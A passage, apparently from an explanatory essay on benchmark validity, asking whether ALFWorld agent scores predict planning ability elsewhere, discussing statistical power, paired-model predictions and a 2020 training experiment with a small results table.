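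Examining residuals keeps the full range of models. For an agent benchmark, the tester could measure general quality by the average score on a set of unrelated tests, then check whether models that do better on ALFWorld than that average predicts also do better than predicted on the outside measure. But detecting a partial correlation of 0.21 with 80% probability would take about 180 models, more than twice the number of configurations Cui and colleagues tested.

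Testers can learn something from far fewer models if they predict the opposite of what the models' general ability suggests. For example, they could choose a model that is weaker overall but unusually good at ALFWorld, and predict in advance that it will beat a stronger model at planning chores in another simulator. They would need several pairs of models like this, because a single result could come from luck or a formatting problem.

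The most direct approach is to change one model and see what else changes. Shridhar and colleagues did this in 2020 by training the same kind of agent for 50,000 episodes in text, in the simulator, or in a mixture of the two. They then tested all three versions in the simulator with perfect perception and movement.

| Training | Familiar rooms | New rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 27.1% | 34.3% |
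| Simulator only | 33.6% | 23.1% |
| Mixture | 21.4% | 23.1% |

The agent trained only in text did best in new rooms, although it had never practiced in the simulator. The agents differed only in their training, so general improvement between models can't explain this. The 11-point advantage over simulator training is about twice its standard error, and the researchers reported each agent's peak score, so the result is moderate evidence that practice in the text games taught a small network something useful outside them. It doesn't show that a current language model's text score predicts how it would do in the simulator.

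Researchers could run a similar experiment by training a current model on ALFWorld and testing it on ProcWorld before and after. A control model would get the same amount of training on text games unrelated to homes. If ALFWorld training helped more than the control training did, even when the agent had to explore with limited reach, that would support a claim about household planning in general. If it helped only with unlimited reach, the model would have learned something much more specific to ALFWorld.
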